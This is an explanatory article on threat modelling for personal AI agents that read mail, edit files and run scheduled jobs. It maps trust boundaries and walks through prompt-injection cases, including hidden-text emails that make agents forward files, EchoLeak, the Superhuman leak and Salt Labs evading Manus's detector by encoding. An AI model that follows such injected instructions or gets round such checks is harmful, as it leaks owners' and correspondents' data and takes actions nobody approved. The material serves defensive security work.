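# Threat modelling for personal AI agents with access to email, files and scheduled tasks

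## What is a threat model of a personal AI agent?

A personal AI agent is a language-model system that acts for one person through tools connected to that person's accounts and files. It can search a mailbox, send a reply, edit a document or keep notes for the following week, and some agents do this on a schedule while the owner is away. A threat model of the agent is a written account of what the system protects, what could go wrong, what people are doing about it and what risk remains. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about its security and privacy. Because analysts work from a drawing or description of the system, they will miss whatever it omits.

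A project manager, for example, has an agent that reads and sends mail from her work account, reads and writes a folder of project documents, and keeps a memory file of notes that it writes in one session and loads in later ones. At 07:00 each weekday, with nobody watching, it reads the overnight mail and writes her a briefing. This arrangement is not unusual. *Manage automations*, a documentation page for OpenClaw, an agent platform that people connect to chat applications such as WhatsApp and Slack, gives a copy-ready command for a job named "Morning brief", which runs at 07:00 with the instruction to summarize overnight updates. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a paper on attacks against agent memory, assumes much the same office assistant, which starts work when the user types a request, when mail or a calendar invitation arrives, or when a scheduled event fires.

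### The four questions

Threat modelling developed around conventional software, and Microsoft employees did much of the early work from about 1999. One of them, Adam Shostack, refined four questions between 2006 and 2014, and by his account most of the field now organises its work around them. Shostack (2024) explains why he worded each question as he did in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

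Shostack starts with the question "What are we working on?" Many people replace "working on" with "building", but he objects that this draws a team into analysing the whole system, including finished parts, where changes are expensive. His wording also suits personal agents better, since the project manager builds nothing and only connects a mailbox, grants a permission and sets a timer. Teams usually answer with a data flow diagram, which shows people, programs and stores of data, with arrows for the data that moves between them. According to a textbook chapter from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the answer should identify users, active components, resources and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees, so something must check them there.

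The drawing needs enough detail to be useful. *Threat Modeling HowTo*, an internal guide at the software company GitLab, shows a diagram with a single arrow between two boxes and says it is correct but yields few specific threats. A drawing with only a mailbox, an arrow and an agent would have the same problem. A useful drawing of the project manager's agent separates the language model from the software that carries out its requests, and shows the memory file as a separate store.

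The next question is "What can go wrong?" Each answer is a threat, meaning something that could harm an asset. An asset is anything the owner wants to protect, whether data, an ability or a correct result. Shostack words the question loosely so that people without security training can contribute. Structured methods such as STRIDE help find threats that were missed. GitLab's guide advises teams to look for threats that are likely or very damaging rather than collect every obscure possibility.

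Shostack allows four kinds of answer to the question "What are we going to do about it?": mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. A mitigation, also called a control, is a measure that makes a threat less likely or less harmful, such as having the agent ask the project manager before it sends anything. If she removes the sending tool from the 07:00 run, she eliminates one way for that run to do harm but loses some convenience. It is also legitimate to leave a risk alone and write down the reason.

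To assess what a mitigation achieves, threat modellers rate the threat twice. Inherent risk is the rating without any mitigations, and residual risk is the rating with only the mitigations that are working now. Suppose a stranger's email could cause the agent to forward a client's contract, and the project manager plans a rule to stop the morning run from emailing anyone outside her company. The inherent risk is high, and the residual risk is equally high until the rule takes effect. The residual risk then falls, but only for the runs that the rule covers.

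Shostack's last question is "Did we do a good job?" At first this was a mechanical check that the team had drawn a diagram and found some threats. It later expanded to include whether the team had filed tickets, and then whether it had fixed the problems. The Manifesto's wording is "a good enough job". Shostack grants that this helps beginners, but he thinks it takes attention away from the long term because "good enough" is hard to define.

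### The agent loop

To draw the system, one has to know what happens between a request and an action. The language model does not touch the mailbox itself. It emits a structured request, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, and other software runs the operation. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the full cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an agent that handles mail works on the same pattern. The project manager's morning run would go like this:

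1. At 07:00 the scheduler starts a run. The agent software assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will receive: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the memory file and the task of writing a briefing.
2. The model takes in this text as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and generates new tokens. The output is either a final message or a tool call, for example a request to list the messages that arrived since the previous evening.
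3. The agent software executes the call. In the version that OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documents, the software first compares the arguments of the call with the tool's schema, a formal description of what the tool accepts. That catches malformed requests. A well-formed request to mail the wrong person would pass.
4. The software appends the result, here the overnight mail, to the context and sends the enlarged context back to the model.
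5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message and asks for no more tools. The run ends there, and the briefing is ready.

Bolin mentions two details that a threat modeller should mark on the drawing. First, each new prompt within a run begins with the whole of the previous prompt. An email that enters the context at 07:01 is therefore still there when the model generates its last tool call, unless the software has condensed a long history into a summary. Second, an agent's output includes the changes made by its tool calls as well as its closing message. The project manager sees a briefing at breakfast, but the agent may also have sent a reply at 07:02 or altered a spreadsheet, and the briefing may not mention either.

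### Why agents strain the method

Engineers have long secured systems by keeping commands separate from data. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) gives the telephone network as an example. The network once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a whistle into the handset could work as a command. In the 1980s, Signaling System 7 fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel.

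An agent has no such second channel. UT Austin's teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* point out that the project manager's request and a stranger's email reach the model as the same kind of tokens. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, an attack in which the agent follows instructions in content it reads as if they came from the user. Agent software does label text. Bolin lists four roles in OpenAI's interface (system, developer, user and assistant), in falling order of priority, which indicate how much weight each piece of text should carry. But a weight influences what the model generates without ruling anything out, so such a label is much weaker than a separate wire.

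It is less clear how much experience with older attacks applies to prompt injection. Schneier on Security compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides commands in database entries. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C calls that comparison dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets an input as an instruction. He sees no equivalent for language models and thinks there may never be one, so he tells risk owners to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product will remove. This is the safer assumption for a threat model, because listing prompt injection as a bug awaiting a patch would understate the residual risk. He also advises judging impact by the worst that an attacker could do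 with direct access to the agent's tools.

Chance is the other difficulty. The software obtains each output by sampling from the model, so the same mailbox could lead to different tool calls on two mornings, and one clean test run proves little. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers on agents like OpenClaw, locate the danger in the coupling: a probabilistic planner, partly shaped by text that outsiders wrote, drives tools that execute each request exactly and with high privileges. They argue that four assumptions of conventional security then give way, and the morning briefing illustrates each of them:

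- Designers can specify acceptable behaviour in advance. "Write me a briefing" leaves open whether the agent may answer an urgent client.
- Testing before release can rule out unsafe behaviour. No test suite contains tomorrow's mail.
- Compromise is an exception. A mailbox that takes messages from strangers will receive hostile ones, and some may work.
- Authority passes cleanly from one party to the next. The right to send mail travels from the project manager through a standing instruction, a model and a tool before a message leaves.

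This argument is based on the agent's architecture, not on measurements, and 37 of the 50 papers are preprints. However, it does not depend on any single result, and readers can check it against the loop above.

The four questions still apply. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Google's approach to AI Agents* applies them to a Google white paper on agent security and finds the main components of a threat model there, although Google did not call it one. The white paper also describes a trade-off that affects any answer to the third question. Restrictions in classical software take little account of context and can block useful work, while the model's own judgement can be manipulated, and Google's researchers consider neither sufficient alone. A threat modeller therefore also has to ask whether each mitigation still holds when an attacker has chosen the model's output.

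### What the project manager has to lose

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) starts its threat model of a personal OpenClaw agent with the assets and the impact of harm to them, then works out how likely an attacker is to cause that harm. This order also makes sense for a layperson, because the project manager knows what she would hate to lose long before she knows how an attack works.

Mail and documents are the obvious assets. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper about company systems, lists several that are easier to overlook, including the agent's tools, the outgoing channels through which data can leave, irreversible actions, and the audit trail (the record of what the agent did). *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) lists two more, the correctness of the agent's output and the integrity of its memory. The list below combines these assets and narrows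 them to one person's agent.

| Asset | Who can write to it or use it | What the project manager fears |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone who knows her address; the agent | Private mail reaches a stranger |
| Ability to send mail in her name | She and the agent | A client acts on a message she never approved |
| Documents folder | She, the agent, and colleagues who share files with her | Files leak, disappear or change unnoticed |
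| Memory file | She and the agent; indirectly, the author of anything the agent takes notes on | A false note steers the agent for weeks |
| 07:00 briefing | The agent, working from other people's mail | It omits a deadline or repeats a lie |
| Record of the agent's actions | The agent software | Nobody can establish what happened overnight |

Far more people can write to the mailbox than to anything else the agent reads. Anyone who knows the address can send it text without permission, which is why *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) uses email to plant false memories. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a test suite built around a simulated email assistant, defines more precisely what an outsider can do. Its attacker controls the sender field, subject and body of an incoming message, and may use a misleading display name, but cannot pose as the user, alter mail in transit from real contacts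 or break into the account. A threat model should state such assumptions explicitly, because each one excludes some attacks. For example, a criminal could take over a colleague's account and send hostile text from an address that the project manager has trusted for years.

*From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026), which also studies personal agents built on OpenClaw, lists three harmful outcomes: disclosure of private assets, unsafe or unauthorized tool actions, and malicious influence that persists across sessions. Google's white paper lists only sensitive data disclosure and "rogue actions", but it usefully defines rogue actions to include unintended ones. An agent that misreads an ambiguous email and cancels a supplier has done damage without any attacker, and the UT Austin slides likewise accept that the text that misleads an agent may be accidental. The slides also explain that disclosure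 is especially serious because it can't be undone. If a competitor reads one of the project manager's contracts, she has no remedy like restoring a deleted file from a backup.

A project manager's correspondents are also at risk. Her mailbox holds a client's prices, a colleague's reason for taking sick leave, and perhaps a job applicant's CV. None of these people chose the agent or can see its settings. They can be harmed if their information leaks or if they receive a false instruction under a name they trust. Published threat models tend to miss them. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) examines how commercial agents store personal details from mail and documents that users paste in, and treats this as a privacy problem for the user. *Trojan Hippo Bench* counts an attack as successful when personal information from the user's own message reaches the attacker. Shostack observes that all threat modelling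 takes some perspective and works better when the team says which. The natural perspective here is the owner's, so someone has to add the correspondents deliberately.

### What the finished document contains

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a public draft that the platform's community maintains, shows how these answers can be written down. It starts with the scope, component by component, and a diagram of five trust boundaries. A table then lists the source, destination, data and protection for each of six data flows. The next section describes 22 threats, grouped by the attacker's aim. A risk matrix rates 13 of them by likelihood and impact, and three worked examples show how separate threats combine into one attack. The draft also lists recommendations for the remaining work, sorted by urgency.

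A threat model for the project manager's agent could be far shorter, perhaps a page with the scope and a diagram, the asset table above, and one entry for each threat. The entries are the most useful part. Each should describe the threat and the assets it affects, list the mitigations and their current status, give the inherent and residual risk ratings, and name the person responsible for the remaining risk. GitLab asks its teams to open a separate issue for every threat, with an assignee and a milestone or due date, and to revisit the model when the feature changes or when people start using it in a new setting. The project manager would revisit hers when she connects a calendar or lets the morning run answer mail as well as read it.

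## Where do its trust boundaries lie?

The project manager has to mark the trust boundaries on the diagram in her one-page threat model before she can fill in the rest. OpenClaw's draft is a useful starting point because it covers a platform that could run an agent like hers. It has five trust boundaries and six data flows.

### OpenClaw's five boundaries

The outermost boundary is channel access, where messages from chat applications reach the gateway, the program that routes them to agents. The gateway checks each sender against an allowlist. According to OpenClaw's *Security* overview page, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. Encryption protects messages in transit.

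Session isolation is a trust boundary behind the gateway. A session is one conversation with its own history, and the software selects it based on the agent, the channel and the sender. Routed messages cross this boundary, where the software also applies each agent's tool policy and logs the transcript.

Two data flows cross the tool execution boundary. Tool calls go from the agent to its tools after a policy check, and requests for web pages go out after the software blocks addresses that could expose internal services. The draft lists a Docker sandbox, which isolates programs from the rest of the computer, as the default place for tools to run. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* appears to differ, describing a default under which commands may run directly on the host computer without approval prompts. The project manager should check the setting on her own installation, because a diagram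 copied from the draft could show a sandbox that isn't in use.

Fetched web pages, emails and webhooks (automatic notices from other services) cross the external content boundary. The software wraps this text in randomly generated tags and adds a security notice for the model.

The supply chain boundary concerns skills, the extensions that users download from OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub. Publishing a skill requires a GitHub account at least 14 days old. ClawHub also scans the code for known patterns of abuse and uses a language model to review the risk. However, an installed skill runs with the agent's privileges, without a sandbox to restrict it.

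The remaining flow carries the agent's responses back to the chat channel through an output filter. The flow table includes the request for a web page but omits the page that comes back, incoming email, the memory file and scheduled jobs. These missing flows matter most to the project manager. A stranger's email reaches her agent as external content, so the sender check at the channel boundary is never applied to it.

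### What two other lists add

Two academic lists fill some of these gaps. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen and colleagues) lists seven boundaries for agents of this type. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate browsers, desktops and other software, lists three. The table matches the two lists as closely as possible, but they do not line up exactly.

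| *Clawed and Dangerous* | OpenClaw's draft | *Securing Computer-Use Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | Channel access, which checks identity only | No counterpart |
| Content and agent | External content | The user's intent and content that arrives at runtime |
| Planning and execution | Tool execution | No separate boundary |
| Agent and tool | Tool execution | Trusted execution channels and external tools |
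| Runtime and host computer | Tool execution | No separate boundary |
| Memory and future sessions | No counterpart | Memory for one task and memory that persists |
| Supply chain and organisation | Supply chain | No separate boundary |
| No counterpart | Session isolation | No counterpart |

Only OpenClaw's list includes a check on who may give the agent orders. Chen and colleagues draw a boundary between user and agent, but their concern there is misunderstanding, which can do harm even when everyone is honest. An analyst who worked only from OpenClaw's draft could overlook a case where the project manager asks the agent to clear out old drafts and it deletes a contract under negotiation.

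Chen and colleagues also split OpenClaw's tool boundary into three parts. Code can check the model's plan before execution, but a tool may do more than its schema describes, and a misbehaving tool may reach other files on the computer. If a calendar extension also uploads the contact list, the request to read the calendar would still pass any check on the plan, and only isolating the extension from the host or the network would limit the damage.

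The survey lists the fewest trust boundaries but defines two of them more precisely. Chen, Liu and colleagues separate the user's words from everything that arrives while the task runs, including tool results and rendered documents. They also separate memory for the current task from memory that persists. This second boundary suggests checking a note both when the agent saves it and when a later session loads it.

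None of the lists includes a separate boundary for the scheduler. The survey comes closest, since it mentions automation triggers among the routes into an agent that differ in origin and trust.

Researchers have studied some of these boundaries far more than others. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 17 deal with content reaching the agent, 8 with the agent and its tools, and 2 with registries and the supply chain. They also compared twelve defences, of which eleven control tool use and none protects the integrity of memory. A boundary may have few published attacks just because few people have tested it.

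### Checks in code and notices to the model

The threat model should also record what enforces each boundary. Code enforces logins, allowlists, file permissions and sandboxes, so they work the same however persuasive an email is. The wrapper and notice around external content are weaker because, although code adds them, they protect the project manager only if the model follows the notice. OpenClaw's trust model therefore says operators should first decide who can talk to the agent, then limit where it can act, and assume throughout that someone can manipulate the model.

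Other checks depend on judgement. ClawHub's risk review includes a model's verdict on each skill, and an approval prompt works only if the person reads it.

Even a good check relies on the text being labelled correctly. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, assumes that the agent already knows which parts of its input to trust, and its problem definition excludes cases where the agent has to work this out from context. The assumption is reasonable for overnight mail, because the software can identify which text came from the mailbox. It fails when the project manager pastes a supplier's email into the chat and asks for a reply. The software receives a single message from its owner, so it labels the supplier's text as hers.

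### The trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts whose compromise defeats every other protection. "Trusted" means that the owner depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. The project manager's base includes the operating-system account that runs the agent, the agent software and its configuration, the stored passwords and access tokens, and her mail provider. OpenClaw advises operators to treat anyone who can change the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator. If she kept that configuration in her shared documents folder, every colleague with write access would become part of the base.

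Whether the model belongs in the trusted base depends on the protection in question. One way to test this is to suppose that an attacker chooses everything the model outputs, and then see which protections still work. Many would in the design that Chen and colleagues recommend, where the software treats the model's output as a proposal and fixed policy checks decide whether a tool runs. If code prevents the morning run from emailing anyone outside the company, an attacker who controls the model's output still can't get around that rule. But the project manager has to rely on the model for an accurate briefing, because no such check can reliably tell whether a summary left out a deadline.

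The model's output is also partly random, which is another reason to rely on it as little as possible. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) draws one boundary between outside data and the model's reasoning, and another between reasoning and execution. Code at the execution boundary helps only if its rule is strict. In the paper's experiments, the probability of compromise rose from 0.24 with one agent to 0.86 with seven, because the controller carried out any action that at least one agent proposed. Seven independent agents, each with a 0.24 chance of compromise, would give about 0.85, so the lenient rule accounts for the increase without any change in the models.

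A model can also become part of the base by accident. OpenClaw's boundary between model and operator is meant to stop the model from changing sensitive settings. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes how the guard on this boundary relied on a list of forbidden settings that developers maintained by hand, and which fell behind as the configuration grew. A manipulated model with access to the owner-only configuration tool could then make lasting changes to settings for command execution, network behaviour and credential forwarding. A list of permitted settings would have failed more safely, because the model could not have changed a new setting until someone added it to the list.

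The diagram may also need more than one box for models. In the design that *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses, a trusted planner fixes the tool calls from the user's request before any untrusted content enters. A separate language model reads the mail, and the analysis allows for an attacker who injects instructions into it. Of the two, only the planner is in the trusted computing base. The paper counts the agent as secure if an injection reveals nothing to the attacker beyond what a reference version of the agent would already leak. This design suits the morning briefing, whose steps are the same every day. It is harder to apply when the right next step depends on what an email contains.

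### One trusted operator per gateway

Who can command the agent matters as much as its components. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, which can contain a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. An earlier edit to its documentation, *docs(security): clarify gateway-node trust boundary in docs*, described the platform as a "personal assistant" with one trusted operator. Under either wording, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them.

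If the project manager adds her agent to a group chat so that a contractor can ask it about deadlines, the contractor shares the agent's authority over her mail and documents. A separate session gives her little protection, because the session key only routes messages to the right conversation and doesn't control access. By default, an agent that runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search every session on the gateway, including other people's transcripts. A sandboxed session has a narrower reach, but an unsandboxed agent can still read its transcript. Agents with a messaging tool can also, by default, send messages to other conversations and through other chat services.

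Stricter settings reduce this reach, and OpenClaw lets operators assign named roles to teammates. It describes these roles as guardrails for collaboration but does not claim that they isolate users from each other. For people who may be hostile to each other, OpenClaw recommends separate gateways with separate credentials, ideally under separate operating-system users or on separate computers.

The one-operator assumption fits the project manager as long as she alone commands the agent. However, it restricts only who may give orders, not who may write text that the agent reads. A client who emails her is not an operator and has never paired a device, but the client's text still enters the agent's context every morning alongside her instructions.

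### A boundary inside the provider's systems

The project manager can find the boundaries described so far by examining her own setup, but others lie inside systems that a provider runs. On 8 September 2026 the security company Check Point reported that an attacker with one ChatGPT account could read Gmail messages through a victim's session on another account. ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are isolated environments with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI keeps different accounts' containers separate. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the containers still need software packages, so OpenAI let them all fetch these from the same internal store.

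Each container's credentials were meant for fetching packages, but they also let it change the labels on stored files, according to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*. A container in another account could then read those labels. Check Point compared the result to a shared clipboard. The sending side split data too large for one label across several, and the receiving side reassembled it.

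The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session, for example through a shared conversation, a custom version of ChatGPT or a prompt that the victim pasted in. The attacker could not simply pick an account and read its mail. After that, a single ordinary message from the victim was enough. ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, fetched the attacker's command from the store, read the connected Gmail account and wrote the result back for the attacker to collect. The victim saw a small label, "Talked to Gmail", but Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) points out that it appeared only after the agent had read the mail, too late to stop it.

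OpenAI has since shut down the store. OpenAI's containers had previously failed to isolate data at other boundaries. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how one user's custom versions of ChatGPT shared a container and could read and overwrite each other's files, until OpenAI fixed this in May 2024. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported a hidden path from the container to the public internet, through which a malicious prompt could leak messages and uploaded files. Both boundaries were in code, and they failed because the isolation did not cover every route.

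A user's diagram of ChatGPT would show her account, her mailbox and an arrow between them, but not the provider's other customers or a package store she has never heard of. The project manager cannot inspect her provider's internal services, but she can add a boundary between her data and the provider's other customers and note that she depends on the provider to enforce it. She can also limit the damage from a failure by restricting what her agent can access. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* notes that the attacker's gain in Check Point's demonstration depended on what the victim's session could already access.

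### Boundaries that move with the task

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) argue in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that the right place for a trust boundary varies with the task, whereas a diagram shows each boundary in one place. If a user asks an agent to find a GitHub repository in a Reddit thread and clone it, the agent has to accept GitHub as a source, although GitHub might be untrusted in another task. If a task involves an email from a named colleague, the agent has to confirm the sender's address but does not necessarily have to trust the email's contents. In a mail program, the paper's boundary goes around the document, so the agent trusts the menus but not the body of a message.

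The system enforces this with two models. A privileged model chooses the actions and sees only the parts of the screen that a rule marks as trusted, because software blacks out the rest. A quarantined model reads the whole screen but can only return values of a fixed type, such as a date or an email address. Before the privileged model can use such a value in an action that matters, the software checks it against an expectation drawn only from trusted sources. For a recipient, that source is the user's contact book, so a lookalike address fails the check even if the email containing it is convincing.

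Seip and colleagues tested this on 78 tasks in which the attacker substitutes a false value, such as a lookalike recipient. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded at least once in three runs on 43.6% of the tasks, while attacks on their system never succeeded. Completion rates were similar, at 53.4% and 50.9%. On 36 ordinary desktop tasks without an attacker, their system completed 30.6%, compared with 58.3% for the unprotected agent, partly because some tasks require acting on information that no trusted source can confirm. In a separate test of ten hard tasks, a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, twice sent a sales report to an impersonator with a lookalike address, while Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks.

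In *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026), the boundary also moves during the task. At the start, only the user's request is trusted. After each tool call, a small trained model splits the result into segments and admits those the task needs. It also uses the admitted segments to choose what to admit next. Zhang and Lu argue that fixed boundaries discard necessary information. As evidence, they report that CaMeL, a defence that derives its rules mainly from the user's request, completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a test suite in which outside content often contains legitimate instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, their method cut the attack success rate on that suite from 37.80% to 4.37% and raised the share of tasks completed.

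Both papers make a good case against a single fixed boundary. Zhang and Lu's boundary depends on a model's judgement of relevance, but relevant text can still be false, such as an invoice from a lookalike supplier when the user has asked the agent to collect invoices. Seip and colleagues' check is stricter because it compares a value with an expectation that the value could not have influenced, but it leaves more tasks unfinished. For an agent that can send mail in someone's name, the stricter check is the better default.

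Neither approach helps if the task itself permits the harm. *APEX* (2026), a paper on checking agents at the point of action, gives the example of a user who authorises a reply based on an email thread. The agent uses the correct tool and replies to the correct recipient, but an attacker controls the reply's content. *APEX* attributes this gap to the user's own authorisation and leaves it to a safety policy written for the task.

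The 07:00 briefing is an easy case because the agent only has to describe the mail, so the software can treat every sentence in it as untrusted throughout. If the project manager also asks the agent to send the sales figures to whoever requested them overnight, the agent has to take the recipient's address from an email, and the software must check that address against her contacts. "Deal with whatever came in overnight" would be riskier, because the mail would then define the task. Seip and colleagues' system returns instructions that vague to the user before it starts.

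### The project manager's boundaries

The table below shows her agent as it stands, before her planned rule on outside recipients takes effect. It assumes a platform with checks like OpenClaw's. Following Seip and colleagues, the column on who can write includes anyone who can change what appears at the source, because the nominal author may not be the only one who can.

| Source | Destination | Who can write at the source | What enforces the check |
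|---|---|---|---|
| Her chat messages | Agent software | She; the author of any text she pastes in | Login and sender allowlist (code) |
| Overnight mail | Model's context | Anyone who knows her address | Wrapper and notice (model) |
| Documents folder | Model's context | She, the agent, and colleagues who share files with her | Sharing permissions control who writes (code); nothing firmer than a notice covers how the text affects the model |
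| Memory file | Context of later runs | She and the agent; indirectly, the author of anything the agent takes notes on | File permissions keep other people out (code); nothing checks the notes |
| Scheduler | Agent software | Anyone who can edit the configuration | Permissions of the operating-system account (code) |
| Model | Tools | Anyone whose text is in the context, by influencing the model | Schema and tool policy (code) |
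| Sending tool | People outside her company | The agent, under the same influence | Nothing until her rule takes effect |
| Skill marketplace | Agent software | Skill publishers | Scans (code and model) and her decision to install |
| Provider's other customers | Her data at the provider | Unknown to her | The provider's isolation (code she cannot inspect) |
| 07:00 briefing | The project manager | Anyone who emailed her overnight, through the model's summary | Her own reading |

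Overnight mail and the sending tool are most dangerous in combination. Anyone can write to the mailbox, the text reaches the model with only a notice as protection, and no code yet restricts where the agent may send mail. The tool policy does not prevent this, because it permits the morning run to send mail.

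## How can text in an email or a file direct the agent?

Indirect prompt injection can exploit the project manager's open mailbox and unrestricted sending tool together. Suppose a stranger wants the client contract in her documents folder. An attack could go like this:

1. On Tuesday evening the stranger sends an email that looks like a query about an invoice. Further down, in text too faint for a person to notice, is an instruction to find the contract and forward it to an outside address.
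2. At 07:00 the run starts and the model requests the overnight mail. The agent software adds the messages to the context, with a wrapper and a security notice around the outside text.
3. The model generates its next output from the whole context. Usually it carries on with the briefing. This time the stranger's instruction outweighs the notice, and the model emits a call to search the documents folder.
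4. The software compares the call with the tool's schema and the tool policy. It passes, because the agent has permission to read that folder.
5. The contract enters the context, and the model emits a call to mail it out. This call passes too.
6. The model returns to the overnight mail and writes the briefing.

Every check in code worked as designed. The last step also helps the attacker, because the project manager sees an ordinary briefing at breakfast. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls an injection covert if it succeeds and leaves no visible trace in the agent's final response. This depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards, and the paper describes an attack designed to make it do so.

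Some attacks don't need the agent's email-sending tool. The security company PromptArmor found one in Superhuman's email assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injected email made the assistant submit content from dozens of other messages, some financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's Google Form. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, traces the flaw to the product's security rules, which let it load images from a Google domain that also hosts Forms. Forms stores data contained in the web address of such a request, so loading an image was enough to send data out. A rule like the project manager's, which covers only outgoing mail, would not have stopped this attack. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

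An attacker can falsify the agent's briefing without triggering a tool call. ReversingLabs describes a demonstration by the research group X-Labs in which hidden text put fabricated numbers and dates into an email summary that read normally.

### The input channels

A threat model should list every route by which outside text can enter the context. The table applies this to the project manager's agent.

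| Channel | Who can write to it | When it reaches her agent |
|---|---|---|
| Message body | Anyone who knows her address; the original author of any quoted or forwarded text | Every morning run |
| Sender name, subject line and preview | The sender | Every morning run, even if the agent opens no message |
| Attachment | The sender, or whoever made the file that the sender passes on | When the agent opens it |
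| Calendar invitation | Anyone who can invite her to a meeting | Not until she connects a calendar |
| Shared document | She, the agent, colleagues with edit access, and the author of anything they paste in | When the agent reads it |
| File name | Whoever names the file, including an outsider who sends it as an attachment | When the agent lists a folder or a message's attachments |
| Web page | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment or buy an advertisement there | When the agent follows a link |
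| Tool result | The service behind the tool, and anyone whose text that service returns | After every tool call |

The model also reads short fields such as subject lines and file names, which people tend to overlook because they think of them as labels. Euro Security's *Prompt injections remain the Achilles’ heel of autonomous AI agents* reports that researchers at the technology company Thales got prompt injections into OpenClaw through metadata fields and hidden content. OpenClaw added countermeasures in version 2026.4.23.

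Text on a web page can also direct an agent that mostly handles mail, since emails often contain links. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports a demonstration by the security company Zenity, whose researchers asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the page directed the browser's agent to message every contact in the user's open WhatsApp session. The message invited the recipients to sign up too, so the attack could spread to the user's contacts.

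Tool results are the broadest category, and most of the other channels arrive through them. Tool results also include text from the tool itself. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, notes that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and inject instructions through what it returns. The memory file is another, indirect channel.

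### EchoLeak and Manus

EchoLeak is the name of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, with the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. The security company Aim Security discovered it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a combination of weaknesses, which correspond to four boundaries:

1. An email from an outsider became part of the material that Copilot could draw on, alongside the organisation's own documents.
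2. The model followed instructions in the text it had retrieved.
3. Copilot had access to the organisation's content, so it could retrieve data well beyond the malicious email.
4. Copilot encoded that data into an outgoing request that the attacker could observe.

The attack described in *EchoLeak* (2025) did not require the victim to click anything. In a Copilot flaw from February 2024, described in *Trust No AI* (2024), an injected email also made the assistant collect mail, but the data left only if the user clicked a link. The subtitle of *EchoLeak* calls the later case the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" means that the product was in actual use. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers and fixed the flaw on its own servers.

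Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Closing any one of the four gaps would have broken this chain, but the fourth is the easiest to overlook. ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, sent Gmail data out from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and browsers might not have detected the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

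An agent can begin to follow instructions hidden in an email even when it warns the user about them. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how security researchers at Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden prompt to Manus, an agent that connects to services such as Gmail. Manus told the user that the email was malicious, but the researchers noticed that it had already begun to follow the instructions when a security mechanism recognised the action as dangerous and interrupted it. Manus had treated the email's content as commands, and only the security mechanism still protected the user.

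They then looked for a form of the text that the detector would not recognise, and an obscure way of encoding program code worked. Manus apparently tried to decode the content to display it, and in doing so executed it on its server. The email had then crossed a second boundary, from text into running code. Manus warned the user only after the code had run. The test code was harmless, and Salt Labs says the flaw is no longer exploitable. A threat model should still record whether each detector blocks an action or only reports it, and when.

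### Input-side mitigations and where they stop

**Marking external content.** OpenClaw wraps external content in tags that include a random element, so an attacker can't forge the closing tag and continue as if outside the wrapper. *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, the injection section of OpenClaw's threat model, says that recommended models largely respect the wrapper but calls it "soft guidance" that an adaptive attacker can weaken.

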